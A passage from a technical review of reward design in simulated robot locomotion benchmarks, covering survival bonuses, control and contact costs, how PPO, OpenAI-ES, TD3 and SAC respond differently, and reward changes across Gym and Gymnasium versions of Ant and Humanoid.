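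They gave a reward of −1 when an episode ended in a fall, so there was a small penalty for falling. But at γ = 0.99, that penalty is equivalent to a survival bonus of only 0.01 per step, which is 1/100 of Walker2d's default bonus and 1/500 of Humanoid's.

Even without a survival bonus, ending the episode when the robot falls discourages falling once it has learned to move forward. For a Walker2d running at 3 metres per second, the discounted future forward reward is about 300 points at γ = 0.99, and a fall loses all of it. The default bonus of 1 per step adds another 100 points to that loss. The bonus therefore matters most at the start of training, when the robot has little forward reward to lose.

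The other penalties may explain why TD3 needed more help in PyBullet. In MuJoCo's Walker2d, full torque on all six motors subtracts only 0.006 points per step, so a robot that stays up without making progress loses almost nothing. PyBullet's reward also penalises unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. If an untrained walker loses more to these penalties than it gains from speed, it benefits from falling sooner. Neither paper tested this explanation, and the two simulators differ in other ways.

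Older results also show that the algorithm matters. In 2016, Duan and colleagues trained a walker with no survival bonus. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, learned to jump forward and fall over, and its return averaged 507 over all of training. On the same reward, TRPO averaged 1,194 and TNPG, a closely related method, averaged 1,383. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so an average of 1,383 requires a mean speed of at least 2.8 metres per second, which shows that these walkers made real progress without a bonus.

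TRPO and TNPG both limit how much the policy changes in one update. Duan and colleagues found that REINFORCE sometimes changed the policy a lot in one update, even at a low learning rate, and suggested that these large changes made it settle too early. On this walker, a better update rule solved a problem that might otherwise have needed a survival bonus.

### How far the evidence supports the bonus

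The experiment by Reda and colleagues supports a narrow version of the defence, because TD3 learned to control PyBullet's Walker2D much better with a bonus of 1 than with none. They warn that they tested only fairly simple robots and a single algorithm, and that other algorithms may respond differently. Other experiments suggest that they do. ARS learned to run as a Humanoid only after Mania and colleagues removed the bonus, whereas SAC learned to control the same robot with a bonus of 2 or 5. It's reasonable to say that the bonus helps some algorithms on some robots, but not that locomotion requires it.

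The right bonus size can also change when researchers move a reward to another robot. *PhySA* (2026), which studies smoother movement in humanoid robots, describes an accidental example. Its reward gave the survival bonus only while a reference point on the robot's body was at least 1.1 metres above the ground, a threshold carried over from the Humanoid-v5 experiments. On the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, that point is 0.793 metres above the ground when the robot stands, so the G1 never received the bonus and lost 10 points on every step.

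If falling ends an episode, losing 10 points per step is equivalent at γ = 0.99 to a reward of 1,000 for falling. With the threshold corrected to scale with the robot's height, the G1 earned the bonus on 94.1% of steps. The method still didn't significantly improve smoothness, so the threshold error, though serious, didn't fully explain the disappointing result.

A survival bonus need not be included in the score, even when it is essential for training. Reda and colleagues left it out of their tests, which let them compare policies trained with different bonuses. In their early-termination experiment, Sun and colleagues trained without the bonus but added it back for evaluation, so that readers could compare the returns with earlier work.

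A broader test would be easy to set up because Gymnasium lets users change the size of the bonus and switch termination on or off without editing the environment's code. Researchers could train several algorithms on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid with bonuses between 0 and 5, and report distance and time upright for each. That would show which algorithms need the bonus and whether they need one as large as the default.

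## Two algorithms that rank differently by reward and by distance

The evidence that algorithms need different survival bonuses comes mostly from separate papers, which also used different simulators and training times. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2020) compares two algorithms on the same robots with the same rewards, measuring both the return and how far each robot travelled towards its target. On four of the five robots, the algorithm with the higher return produced robots that mostly stood still.

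### PyBullet's six reward terms

The robots were PyBullet's versions of Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid. Their reward at each step is the sum of six terms:

| Term | What it depends on | Humanoid | Other four robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | speed towards the target | the speed itself | the speed itself |
| Survival bonus | staying upright | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Electricity cost | action times joint speed, averaged over the motors | weight −8.5 | weight −2.0 |
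| Stall cost | squared action, averaged over the motors | weight −0.425 | weight −0.1 |
| Joint-limit cost | number of joints at their limit | −0.1 each | −0.1 each |
| Fall cost | falling | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The stall cost is the usual control cost, averaged over the motors instead of summed. The electricity cost roughly tracks the power the motors use, so it is close to zero when the joints don't move. HalfCheetah gets a survival bonus here, although it has none in MuJoCo.

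A robot that holds still for a full episode of 1,000 steps collects 1,000 points from the bonus, or 2,000 if it is a Humanoid. It also avoids nearly all of the electricity cost that a walking robot incurs.

Pagliuca and colleagues compared OpenAI-ES, the evolution strategy from Salimans and colleagues, with PPO. OpenAI-ES scored each perturbed copy of the policy by its total reward over one episode, or three for Humanoid. Its policies were almost deterministic, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the actions. PPO drew its actions from a much wider distribution and adjusted the spread during training. It ran with the default settings of OpenAI's Baselines library.

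Each algorithm trained ten times on each robot, for 50 million steps per run. (The table of parameters in the paper's 2019 preprint lists a longer run for Humanoid.)

### Higher returns from robots that stood still

OpenAI-ES, an evolution strategy, had a higher return than PPO on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant, and a lower return on Humanoid. A researcher who compared only returns would have recommended OpenAI-ES for four of the five robots.

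Measured by distance, however, PPO's robots were much better than OpenAI-ES's at walking towards the target. In most runs on the four smaller robots, OpenAI-ES had found a posture the robot could hold without moving. Its Humanoid couldn't stay still without falling, so it moved about on the spot to delay the fall as long as possible.

A Walker2D that moves at 1 metre per second, loses 0.5 points per step to penalties and falls after 600 steps earns about 900 points, compared with nearly 1,000 for one that stands still.

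For any of the four smaller robots, choosing the algorithm with the higher return would have meant choosing the one that walked a shorter distance. With ten runs per robot, this result is hard to attribute to an unlucky seed.

### New rewards for the evolution strategy

Pagliuca and colleagues then tried to design rewards that would make robots trained with OpenAI-ES walk. They started by rewarding only speed and added a term only when they saw a problem in a robot's behavior.

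Rewarding speed alone was enough for Hopper and Walker2D. These robots can't tip sideways, which makes balancing easier. HalfCheetah can't tip sideways either, but in some runs it didn't use all its joints properly. A penalty of 0.1 for each joint at its limit fixed this, and it then moved well in all ten runs.

Ant learned to walk in only some runs with those two terms. In the others it slid forward and fell, or stayed still. These Ants had no survival bonus to collect, so the bonus does not explain every motionless robot. Adding a bonus of 0.01 per step and a stall cost with a weight of 0.01 gave good results in every run. A motionless Ant could then earn only 10 points from the bonus in a full episode, compared with 1,000 under the original reward.

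Humanoid was the hardest. With the four terms that worked for Ant, it made physically unrealistic jumps towards the target and then fell. It jumped by exploiting the simulator's joint limits. When a joint goes past its limit, the simulator applies a torque to push it back. The Humanoid kept pushing its joints past their limits for several steps and then reversed its motors, so that the motors and the simulator pushed in the same direction and launched it forward.

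A penalty for pushing joints beyond their limits stopped the jumps. Pagliuca and colleagues also raised the bonus to 0.75, to make falls less likely, and subtracted 0.1 for each radian the robot faced away from its target. Humanoid then walked fairly well in most runs. The new reward had six terms, as many as the original.

### PPO on the new rewards

Pagliuca and colleagues also trained PPO on the rewards they had built for OpenAI-ES:

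| Robot | Rebuilt reward | What happened to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | speed | never started to improve |
| Walker2D | speed | never started to improve |
| HalfCheetah | speed and joint-limit cost | improved, then got worse |
| Ant | the same, with a bonus of 0.01 and a small stall cost | improved, then got worse |
| Humanoid | the same, with a bonus of 0.75, a penalty for pushing past joint limits and a cost for facing the wrong way | no comparable drop |

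PPO did much worse with the rebuilt rewards than with the original ones on every robot except Humanoid. Pagliuca and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a large bonus to start making progress and to train stably, and that the original cost terms also help. The Humanoid result fits this, since only its rebuilt reward kept a sizeable bonus, though it was cut from 2.0 to 0.75. But Humanoid is only one robot, and its reward differed in other ways too.

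Predictably, OpenAI-ES did well on rewards that people had adjusted while watching it. PPO's failures are more informative, especially on Hopper and Walker2D, where the new reward was the simplest possible statement of the task. The original reward led OpenAI-ES to learn something other than the intended task, but PPO could not learn the task without it.

Pagliuca and colleagues left PPO's settings at their defaults. In the 2016 benchmark by Duan and colleagues, TRPO, a close relative of PPO, learned to move a walker in MuJoCo without any bonus. PPO's failure may therefore depend on PyBullet's robots or on the default settings, so it doesn't show that PPO always needs a bonus.

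Pagliuca and colleagues argue that a fair comparison between the two kinds of algorithm should give each one a reward that suits it. The returns would then be in different units, so the comparison would need a common measure, such as distance. It would also have to limit the effort put into designing each reward, because otherwise one algorithm could win only because its reward had been tuned for longer.

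### Do random actions explain the difference?

Pagliuca and colleagues suggest that the two algorithms respond differently because one's policy is almost deterministic and the other's actions vary widely at random. The first policy can find a stable pose and repeat it, so a large bonus leads it to stand still. The second keeps losing its balance because of its random actions, so it can't settle into a fixed pose. It has to learn not to fall before it can learn to walk, and the bonus rewards it for not falling.

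This would explain both parts of the result, but the 2020 paper proposes it without testing it. OpenAI-ES and PPO differ in much more than the noise in their actions. OpenAI-ES perturbs the network's parameters and evaluates the changes over whole episodes, while PPO estimates which individual actions earned more reward than expected.

*Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Milano and Nolfi, 2022) reports two relevant follow-up experiments. One varied the action noise in OpenAI-ES on PyBullet's Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 improved performance on Hopper and Humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2D. Noise like PPO's, which starts with a standard deviation near 1, made performance significantly worse on all three.

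Large action noise therefore makes these tasks harder for an evolution strategy, as the hypothesis requires. But the experiment didn't compare each noise level with and without the survival bonus, so it can't show whether noise stops OpenAI-ES from standing still, or whether a noisy OpenAI-ES would need the bonus to walk.

The other experiment tested four algorithms with and without the bonus. It used Hopper, Walker2D and Bipedal Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot has to cross difficult terrain. Milano and Nolfi trained each combination ten times and measured the distance travelled by the best agent from each run. These were the results on Hopper and Walker2D:

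| Algorithm | Policy | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | deterministic or nearly so | walked | stood still |
| PPO | stochastic | fell after a few steps | did better |
| TD3 | deterministic | failed on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | did better |
| SAC | stochastic | walked in most runs | similar average distance, with less variation |

OpenAI-ES and PPO behaved as Pagliuca and colleagues would have predicted, but TD3 and SAC did not. TD3 benefited from the survival bonus despite its deterministic policy, and SAC usually walked without the bonus even though its policy is stochastic.

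The explanation could still hold for TD3. Its policy is deterministic, but it adds random noise to its actions during training, which disturbs the robots' movements. This argument doesn't work for SAC, which also acts at random during training. Milano and Nolfi conclude that the algorithms must also differ in how well they explore. They point out that SAC's objective rewards randomness in its actions, which helps it try more movements.

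The effect of the bonus also depends on the task. PPO needed it on Hopper, but on Bipedal Hardcore all four algorithms, including PPO, learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far with it.

Milano and Nolfi saw a similar preference for static solutions in Atari games. In Breakout and Centipede, OpenAI-ES moved the player to one spot and kept it there. This earned more reward than PPO's strategy in Centipede but less in Breakout, where PPO learned to intercept the ball from different positions. A nearly deterministic policy therefore isn't always at a disadvantage, since staying in one place is sometimes the best strategy.

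Random actions don't guarantee a lively gait either. *PhySA* trained PPO on a reward similar to that of MuJoCo's Humanoid-v5, with a survival bonus of 5. Over eight seeds, the robots walked at about 0.84 metres per second or faster. Even so, the paper attributes to the reward a knee-locked posture in which the robot survives for many steps without moving at the intended speed. When they acted deterministically, these robots fell after 244 steps on average, so they had not found a pose they could hold for the whole episode.

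### Discounting as another explanation

OpenAI-ES adds up the whole episode's reward without discounting, while PPO normally discounts. This difference could produce both the ranking by reward and the ranking by distance, even if the two policies were equally noisy.

With PyBullet's bonus of 1 and no costs, a robot moving at 1 metre per second must stay up for more than 500 steps to earn more than it would by standing still if rewards are undiscounted, but only 69 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. Discounting therefore makes PPO much less likely to learn to stand still, and more likely to learn to dive forward when there is no bonus.

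But discounting can't be the full explanation, because TD3 and SAC also discount and still responded differently. Neither Pagliuca and colleagues nor Milano and Nolfi varied the discount factor on its own. A direct test would be to train PPO with several discount factors, with and without the bonus, and to run OpenAI-ES on discounted returns.

There is evidence from a simpler setting that the discount factor alone can change which rewards work. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its real task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions, which assigned different values to being hungry, thirsty, both or neither, and judged each agent by the real task.

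Booth and colleagues found that some rewards that worked well for Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with one discount factor worked badly with another. The same happened when they changed the learning rate or switched between algorithms, including PPO. The rankings of the rewards were largely uncorrelated across these changes.

Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. A reward is overfit to one setup if some other reward does worse in that setup but better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. In a separate study, they asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task, and 68% overfit their reward to the algorithm and settings they chose.

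A grid world is very different from a walking robot, so we can't use these figures to estimate how common the problem is in locomotion. But they show that it can occur without evolution strategies or a survival bonus. The problem also makes it harder to interpret ablation studies, which remove one part of an algorithm to see whether it helps. If researchers tuned the reward with that part in place, removing it may lower performance simply because the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

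### Rewards tuned for PPO on humanoid robots

PPO has been the standard algorithm for training robots in simulation, so researchers have usually tuned their rewards with it. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) encountered the effects of this tuning when they developed a faster version of TD3. FastTD3 runs many simulated robots in parallel and learns from very large batches of their experience.

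The FastTD3 paper compares FastTD3 and PPO on walking with the Unitree G1 humanoid in MuJoCo Playground, a newer suite of simulated robot tasks. With the existing reward, PPO learned a natural gait, while FastTD3 learned one with abrupt arm movements that the researchers considered unusable on a real robot. They then strengthened the reward's penalty terms until FastTD3 walked smoothly. When they trained PPO on this new reward, it learned slowly, and the resulting gait was too slow to be useful.

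This is the same kind of crossover that Pagliuca and colleagues found, though the evidence is weaker. Seo and colleagues show and describe the four gaits but don't measure them, and they only hypothesise that the cause is that existing rewards were tuned for PPO. The penalties made the difference here, whereas the survival bonus was the main issue for OpenAI-ES and PPO.

The finding also affects how to read the paper's other results, because Seo and colleagues used the PPO-tuned reward for everything except this analysis and the tests on real robots. FastTD3 trained faster than PPO in their MuJoCo Playground comparison, but with that same reward it learned a gait on the G1 that they wouldn't deploy. They acknowledge that episode return may not capture how useful a policy is in practice.

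Seven months later, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), a team that included three of the six FastTD3 researchers, reported that nearly the same set of rewards could work for several algorithms after all. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, it worked for FastTD3, PPO and FastSAC, a fast version of SAC, on both the G1 and another humanoid, the Booster T1. The set had fewer than ten terms, while similar projects often use more than 20. It included a survival bonus, rewards for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalties for things like crossed feet and jerky actions.

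The penalties started small and grew as the robots learned to stay up longer. This may have helped the rewards work for all three algorithms, because it penalized clumsy movements less early in training, although the paper doesn't test that explanation. The learning curves show only the reward for matching the commanded forward and sideways speed, so a robot couldn't improve its curve just by collecting the bonus.

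FastSAC and FastTD3 trained much faster than PPO in this comparison, and PPO struggled when strong pushes hit the robot every one to three seconds. The result shows that algorithms can share a reward, which is useful for benchmarks, but the shared reward may not suit them equally well. The paper doesn't report a search for a reward that would help PPO cope with the pushes. The discount factor still needed adjusting between tasks. For FastSAC, 0.97 worked well on simple walking tasks and 0.99 on the harder task of copying human movements.

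Papers still commonly compare algorithms using a single reward. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained PPO, SAC and TD3 to imitate 13 recorded movements on the Unitree H1 humanoid, with five seeds for each movement. All three used the same reward and settings file. PPO had the highest return at about 1,530, followed by SAC at 1,260 and TD3 at 1,080, and the paper gives this as one reason for making PPO the default.

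Episode lengths were similar for all three algorithms, at roughly 900 to 925 steps, so PPO didn't win just by staying upright longer. Most return comparisons don't rule out that explanation. But we can't tell from this experiment whether the ranking would stay the same with a reward or settings chosen for SAC or TD3.

Automated reward design could make this kind of tuning more common. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes several candidate rewards, the system trains a policy on each, and the results guide the next round. In one example, the system trains a PPO policy on each candidate for a million steps and keeps the reward that produced the best policy. That reward was selected for PPO at that training length, and another algorithm might need a different one.

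The paper also found that a high score doesn't guarantee a normal walk. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the paper's authors judged the movements of all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the team wrote two policies by hand that earned comparable rewards, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place.

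## Ant and Humanoid rewards that changed between software versions

Ant and Humanoid lost one of their four reward terms when users upgraded the simulator, but the environments' names stayed the same. As a result, for several years, two papers that compared algorithms on Ant often used different rewards, although readers would assume the rewards were the same.

The changes are easier to follow with the version history in view. This one combines the Farama Foundation's documentation with its two lists of releases, the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*:

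| Version | First release | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | Gym 0.0.1, 2016 | original environments |
| v1 | Gym 0.1.0 | fixed configuration errors and raised the time limit to 1,000 steps |
| v2 | Gym 0.9.5, January 2018 | newer bindings, the code that lets Python programs call MuJoCo |
| v3 | Gym 0.12.0 | let users change reward weights and other settings |
| v4 | Gym 0.24.0, May 2022 | switched to DeepMind's own bindings; no contact cost by default in Ant, none at all in Humanoid |
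| v5 | Gymnasium 1.0.0, October 2024 | restored the contact cost and fixed the survival bonus |

Gymnasium's April 2026 release, 1.3.0, added no new version of the robots, so v5 is still the current one.

### Contact forces that were always zero

In v2 and v3, Ant's observation contains 111 numbers. The first 27 describe the robot's posture and movement, and the other 84 are the external forces and torques on its body parts, clipped to between −1 and 1. The contact cost uses the same 84 numbers, so an error in them affects both the observation and the reward.

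MuJoCo 2.0 came out on 1 October 2018, according to *mujoco.org*. In June 2019 a user reported in the Gym GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that, with the new simulator, the last 84 numbers in Ant's observation were zero at every step, even though Ant was touching the ground. Another user saw the same thing in Humanoid and pointed out that the reward now differed between MuJoCo 2.0 and earlier versions, because the cost calculated from contact forces was also zero.

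A maintainer responded by keeping Gym on the older MuJoCo. People could still override that requirement, and some had already published results with MuJoCo 2.0. One user asked whether those papers could be trusted. Another replied that comparing them with results from the older simulator was pointless, but that comparisons between methods run on the same version were as valid as ever. The first user still worried that papers could show algorithm Y beating algorithm X under MuJoCo 2.0 even though X was better under 1.5.

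A comparison within one version shows which algorithm gets more reward in that environment. But readers usually take it as a result about "Ant" in general, and nobody in the thread had tested whether the ranking holds in other versions.

A maintainer closed a second report, GitHub's *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, in favour of an older thread. A user objected that the issue was important because contact forces are part of the reward, and shared their own fix. The code gave the same rewards as MuJoCo 1.5 for identical states, but the user warned that only the exact versions used in a paper would guarantee a match. Some Ant-v2 scores may therefore come from patched copies of the environment.

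More than two years later, on 4 February 2022, JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that every contact force was still zero after 10 million steps of random actions in Ant. The usual advice was to downgrade MuJoCo, but Gym's own installation instructions specified version 2.1. JamesKCS also believed that the older simulator needed a paid licence, until another user pointed to a free one. The forces returned with MuJoCo 1.5.

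### The experiment behind Ant-v4

The volunteers who had taken over Gym's maintenance released v4 with the new bindings in May 2022. These bindings could supply the contact forces again, but the maintainers left the forces out of Ant by default. Setting `use_contact_forces=True` added the forces to the observations and the contact cost to the reward. The Farama Foundation said in the release notes that v4 should have the same training curves as v3, and that turning the forces on had made Ant's performance significantly worse.

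That explanation was based on a flawed experiment. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* reproduces a December 2022 bug report by Andreas Kallinteris, who later co-wrote *Gymnasium*. He pointed out that the runs with and without contact forces had used different reward functions, so their returns weren't comparable. The maintainer Rodrigo de Lazcano agreed and apologised. He said it was wrong to claim that the forces in the observations degraded performance, and planned to run new experiments that weekend.

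He may have conceded too much. The contact cost can subtract only a few dozen points from an Ant's return (the calculation is below). If performance dropped by more than that, the rest of the drop would have to come from the 84 additional inputs, or from some effect of a very small cost on what the robot learned. The release notes don't give the size of the drop, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra inputs hurt learning.

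Humanoid-v4 had no such switch. In one place, the Farama Foundation says a bug made its contact cost always zero; in another, it says v4 had removed the term. Either way, the reward included no contact cost in v4 or in the unpatched Humanoid run with the affected simulator versions.

The maintainers first hoped that a note in the documentation would make a new version unnecessary, but they released v5 on 8 October 2024. In v5, the Ant and Humanoid rewards subtract the contact cost unless the user sets its weight to zero.

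### How many points the contact cost is worth

The following estimates are calculated from the documented formulas, not measured.

Ant's contact cost is 0.0005 times the sum of the squared forces. Of the 84 numbers, six belong to the fixed world around the robot and are always zero, which leaves 78. Clipping means that none of them can exceed 1 when squared. The most Ant can lose is therefore

78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 points per step, or 39 points per 1,000-step episode.

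The real maximum is probably lower. When JamesKCS ran a million random steps with MuJoCo 1.5, only 54 of the numbers were ever nonzero, because four leg segments never touched anything. That gives a limit of 27 points per episode.

Clipping also makes the term depend mostly on how many body parts are touching something. Ant weighs 0.91 kg according to the Farama Foundation, so each foot of a standing Ant carries about 2.2 newtons, which exceeds the limit of 1. A gentle step and a hard landing can therefore receive the same penalty. An Ant standing on four feet loses at most 12 points per episode.

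The missing contact cost barely matters for Ant's score, since 39 points is about 1% of the 3,580 that Mania and colleagues used as Ant's threshold. It does not explain why one paper might report 3,000 on Ant and another 4,000.

The contact cost can be much larger for Humanoid, because its forces aren't clipped. Only the total cost is capped, at 10 points per step, which is twice the survival bonus. The cost grows with the square of the force, and a single force would have to be about 4,500 newtons to reach the cap. One contact of 500 newtons subtracts 0.125 points, so a Humanoid with such a contact on every step would lose 125 points per episode. A robot that lands hard could lose far more. The formula doesn't determine how much typical policies lost, and an average contact cost from a trained Humanoid would be more useful than the cap.

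The point limits don't apply to the effect of the changed observations. A policy that receives contact forces can detect which feet are on the ground, while one that receives zeros has to infer this from joint angles and speeds. One user in the 2019 thread suggested that Ant might therefore be harder under MuJoCo 2.0, but the v4 release notes report that Ant did worse with the forces than without them. Either could be true for some algorithm, because the 84 extra inputs also give a network more to learn. Separating the effect of the observations from that of the reward would require training the same algorithm with the forces in the observations, in the reward, in both and in neither.

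### A bonus on the step when the robot falls

Before v5, Ant and Humanoid received the survival bonus even on a step when they had fallen. A fall normally ends the episode, so the error added only one extra bonus, 1 point for Ant and 5 for Humanoid. It did not change the score of a robot that reached the time limit upright.

That is negligible in a final score, but the Farama Foundation says that removing the extra bonus made learning faster. The announcement gives no figures and refers readers to a GitHub discussion. One possible reason is that many algorithms start with estimates of future reward close to zero. At that stage, the reward on the step of the fall is one of the few signals that falling is bad, and the old code gave the robot the same bonus for falling as for staying up. If so, a bug that changes the final score by only 5 points could still affect how fast the robot learns early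 in training. This would matter most in papers that count how many steps an algorithm needs to reach a threshold.

### Errors in the separate reward terms

The environments return the separate reward terms in a record called `info`, which researchers can use to see how much of a score came from speed. Before v5, some entries in `info` were wrong.

In Ant, the value logged as the control cost was sometimes the contact cost. At full torque the control cost is 4 points per step and the contact cost is at most 0.039, so this mistake could make the penalty for effort look about a hundred times too small. Some environments logged the control cost without multiplying it by its weight. The logged positions of Ant and Humanoid lagged by one simulation step. For Ant that is a hundredth of a second, or 3 cm at 3 metres per second, so distances calculated from the old logs are still usable.

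These errors did not change the reward that the algorithm received and affected only people who examined its individual terms. Until v5, Humanoid also used different names for its entries than other robots did, such as `reward_linvel` instead of `reward_forward`, so a script written for Ant would not have worked on it.

### Changes to the robots themselves

Version 5 also changed the friction of Walker2d's feet. In earlier versions the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, and v5 set both to 1.9. A policy that favoured one leg in v4 may have been adapting to the uneven grip. The reward formula for forward speed stayed the same, but the gait that earns the most from it may have changed.

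Humanoid's model changed slightly in Gym 0.21.0, released on 2 October 2021. The Farama Foundation warns that results from before and after that release aren't comparable, even though the names Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3 stayed the same. Keeping those names broke Gym's rule of giving every changed environment a new version number. In the same release, Pendulum became v1 after a minor correction to its physics.

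### What to check before comparing two Ant scores

The Farama Foundation gives this guidance on which versions are comparable:

- v2 and v3 train identically if the user keeps the default settings.
- Results from v2 or v3 can be compared with v4, except for Ant and Humanoid.
- v4 and v5 differ, although HalfCheetah and Swimmer behave identically in both.

The first rule needs a qualification, because it holds only if both papers also used the same simulator. "Ant-v2" can mean an environment with contact forces or one without. There are at least five Ants in all:

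| Environment | Numbers the policy reads | Contact cost |
|---|---|---|
| v2 or v3 with MuJoCo 1.5 | 111, including working contact forces | subtracted |
| v2 or v3 with MuJoCo 2.0 or 2.1, unpatched | 111, of which 84 are always zero | always zero |
| v4 with default settings | 27 | none |
| v4 with `use_contact_forces=True` | 111, including working contact forces | subtracted |
| v5 | 105, without the six that were always zero | subtracted |

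A reader therefore needs to know the library, the environment version, the simulator version and any settings the researchers changed. For example, EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* documents a faster reimplementation of the same robots and lists 27 observation values for both Ant-v4 and Ant-v5, whereas Gymnasium's Ant-v5 has 105.

If a paper leaves out these details, a small difference between its Ant scores and another paper's means very little. A large difference could come from the observations or from sources of variation unrelated to the environment's version, but not directly from the contact cost.

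### Seeds and codebases can matter more than the bugs

Two replication studies had measured some of those other sources before anyone reported the contact-force bug. Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested TRPO and DDPG, two common baseline algorithms, on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Varying settings such as network size, batch size and reward scale changed the results substantially, so a baseline could look weak just because it was run with poor settings. They also warned that repeated runs with the same settings varied a lot, and recommended averaging over many seeds.

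Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) extended this work to the algorithms PPO and ACKTR and the robots Walker2d and Swimmer in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. In their best-known experiment, they ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. Papers at the time often reported five runs or fewer.

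They also compared three public implementations of TRPO and three of DDPG. Even with matching settings, implementations of the same algorithm performed very differently because of details that the papers describing them didn't mention.

The ranking of algorithms also depended on the robot. DDPG had the highest average return on HalfCheetah, at about 5,000 compared with 1,250 for TRPO. On Hopper, TRPO did better, with about 3,000 compared with 1,600 for DDPG. Henderson and colleagues attribute this to stability, since HalfCheetah is hard to topple and Hopper falls easily. But Hopper also gives a survival bonus and ends the episode when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah does neither, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the body from that of the reward and the termination rule.

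Ant's missing 39 points are trivial compared with differences of this size. Seeds and implementation details would cause problems even if every environment had a perfect reward. Reward scale is part of the reward, but it can affect training without changing the best policy. Multiplying every reward by 0.1, for example, had a large effect on DDPG because it changes the size of the numbers the networks have to learn.

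Henderson and colleagues also noticed that the Swimmer robot could get stuck in a local optimum in which it curled up and flailed instead of swimming, for a return of about 130. A learning curve that rises to 130 looks like successful training, a problem that better statistics can't fix. Only a video of the policy revealed the flailing, so they recommended that researchers show videos alongside the returns.

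The added reward terms can't explain the flailing Swimmer's 130 points, because its only added term is a tiny control cost. At 25 points per metre, that return means the robot travelled about 5 metres in 40 seconds. The return therefore reflected distance quite well, unlike the return of a Humanoid that scores 5,000 by standing still. Neither the return nor the distance would show how the Swimmer moved.

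### What has changed in reporting

The statistical advice has had the clearest follow-up. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed ways to report uncertainty when there are only a few runs. They recommended confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores so that one lucky or failed run can't dominate, and they released software to calculate both. These methods help researchers judge whether a difference in return is real, but not whether two papers used the same reward or whether the robot walked.

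Each benchmark environment's page now lists the changes between versions. Since 2022, Gym and its successor have used separate signals for episodes that end in termination and those that reach the time limit. The Farama Foundation justified this change by saying that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning algorithms were wrong because they treated the two as the same. Reda and colleagues had corrected the same error in their experiments.

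In June 2025 the Farama Foundation moved the v2 and v3 environments to a separate package, Gymnasium-Robotics, where they remain available for reproducing earlier work. A researcher who wants to reproduce an old Ant score still has to find out which version of MuJoCo the original paper used.

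## What the control cost does in HalfCheetah and Ant

The contact cost that disappeared from Ant's reward amounted to at most 39 points per episode. The control cost, which stayed in the reward throughout, can subtract 4,000 points per episode, compared with at most 3 in Hopper.

### The same term in five robots

The control cost is highest when every motor runs at full torque. Most of the robots accept commands between −1 and 1, so each motor adds at most 1 to the sum of squared actions. Humanoid accepts commands between −0.4 and 0.4, so each of its motors adds at most 0.16. If an untrained robot picks its commands uniformly at random, the average squared command is a third of the maximum.

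The weights and ranges below come from the Farama Foundation's documentation of version 5. The costs are calculated, not measured.

| Robot | Motors | Control weight | Largest cost per step | Average cost of random actions per step | Survival bonus per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 5 |
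| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | none |
| Ant | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 1 |

A Hopper that uses full torque for a whole episode loses 3 points to the control cost, and it can gain 3 points by moving forward less than 3 centimetres. The control cost is negligible in practice for Hopper and Walker2d. An Ant at full torque, by contrast, has to move at 4 metres per second for its forward reward to equal its control cost.

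Effort can therefore hide a lot of movement in an Ant score. Suppose three Ants all finish a full episode with 3,580 points, the threshold that Mania and colleagues used, and each applies a constant level of torque to every motor. Ignoring the contact cost, they would have travelled very different distances:

| Torque, as a share of the maximum | Control cost per step | Mean speed | Distance in 50 seconds |
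|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 2.6 m/s | 131 m |
| 50% | 1 | 3.6 m/s | 179 m |
| 100% | 4 | 6.6 m/s | 329 m |

No real gait uses constant torque, but the range shows that readers can infer little about an Ant's speed from its return unless the paper also reports the control cost.

### Why an untrained Ant does better by lying still

An Ant that outputs zero torque earns the survival bonus of 1 on every step as long as its torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground. The bonus doesn't depend on the Ant's orientation, so an Ant lying on its back can earn it too. An Ant that earns the bonus this way for 1,000 steps would score between 961 and 1,000 points, depending on the contact cost. This score range is calculated, because the Farama Foundation's Ant page doesn't list a score for zero torque.

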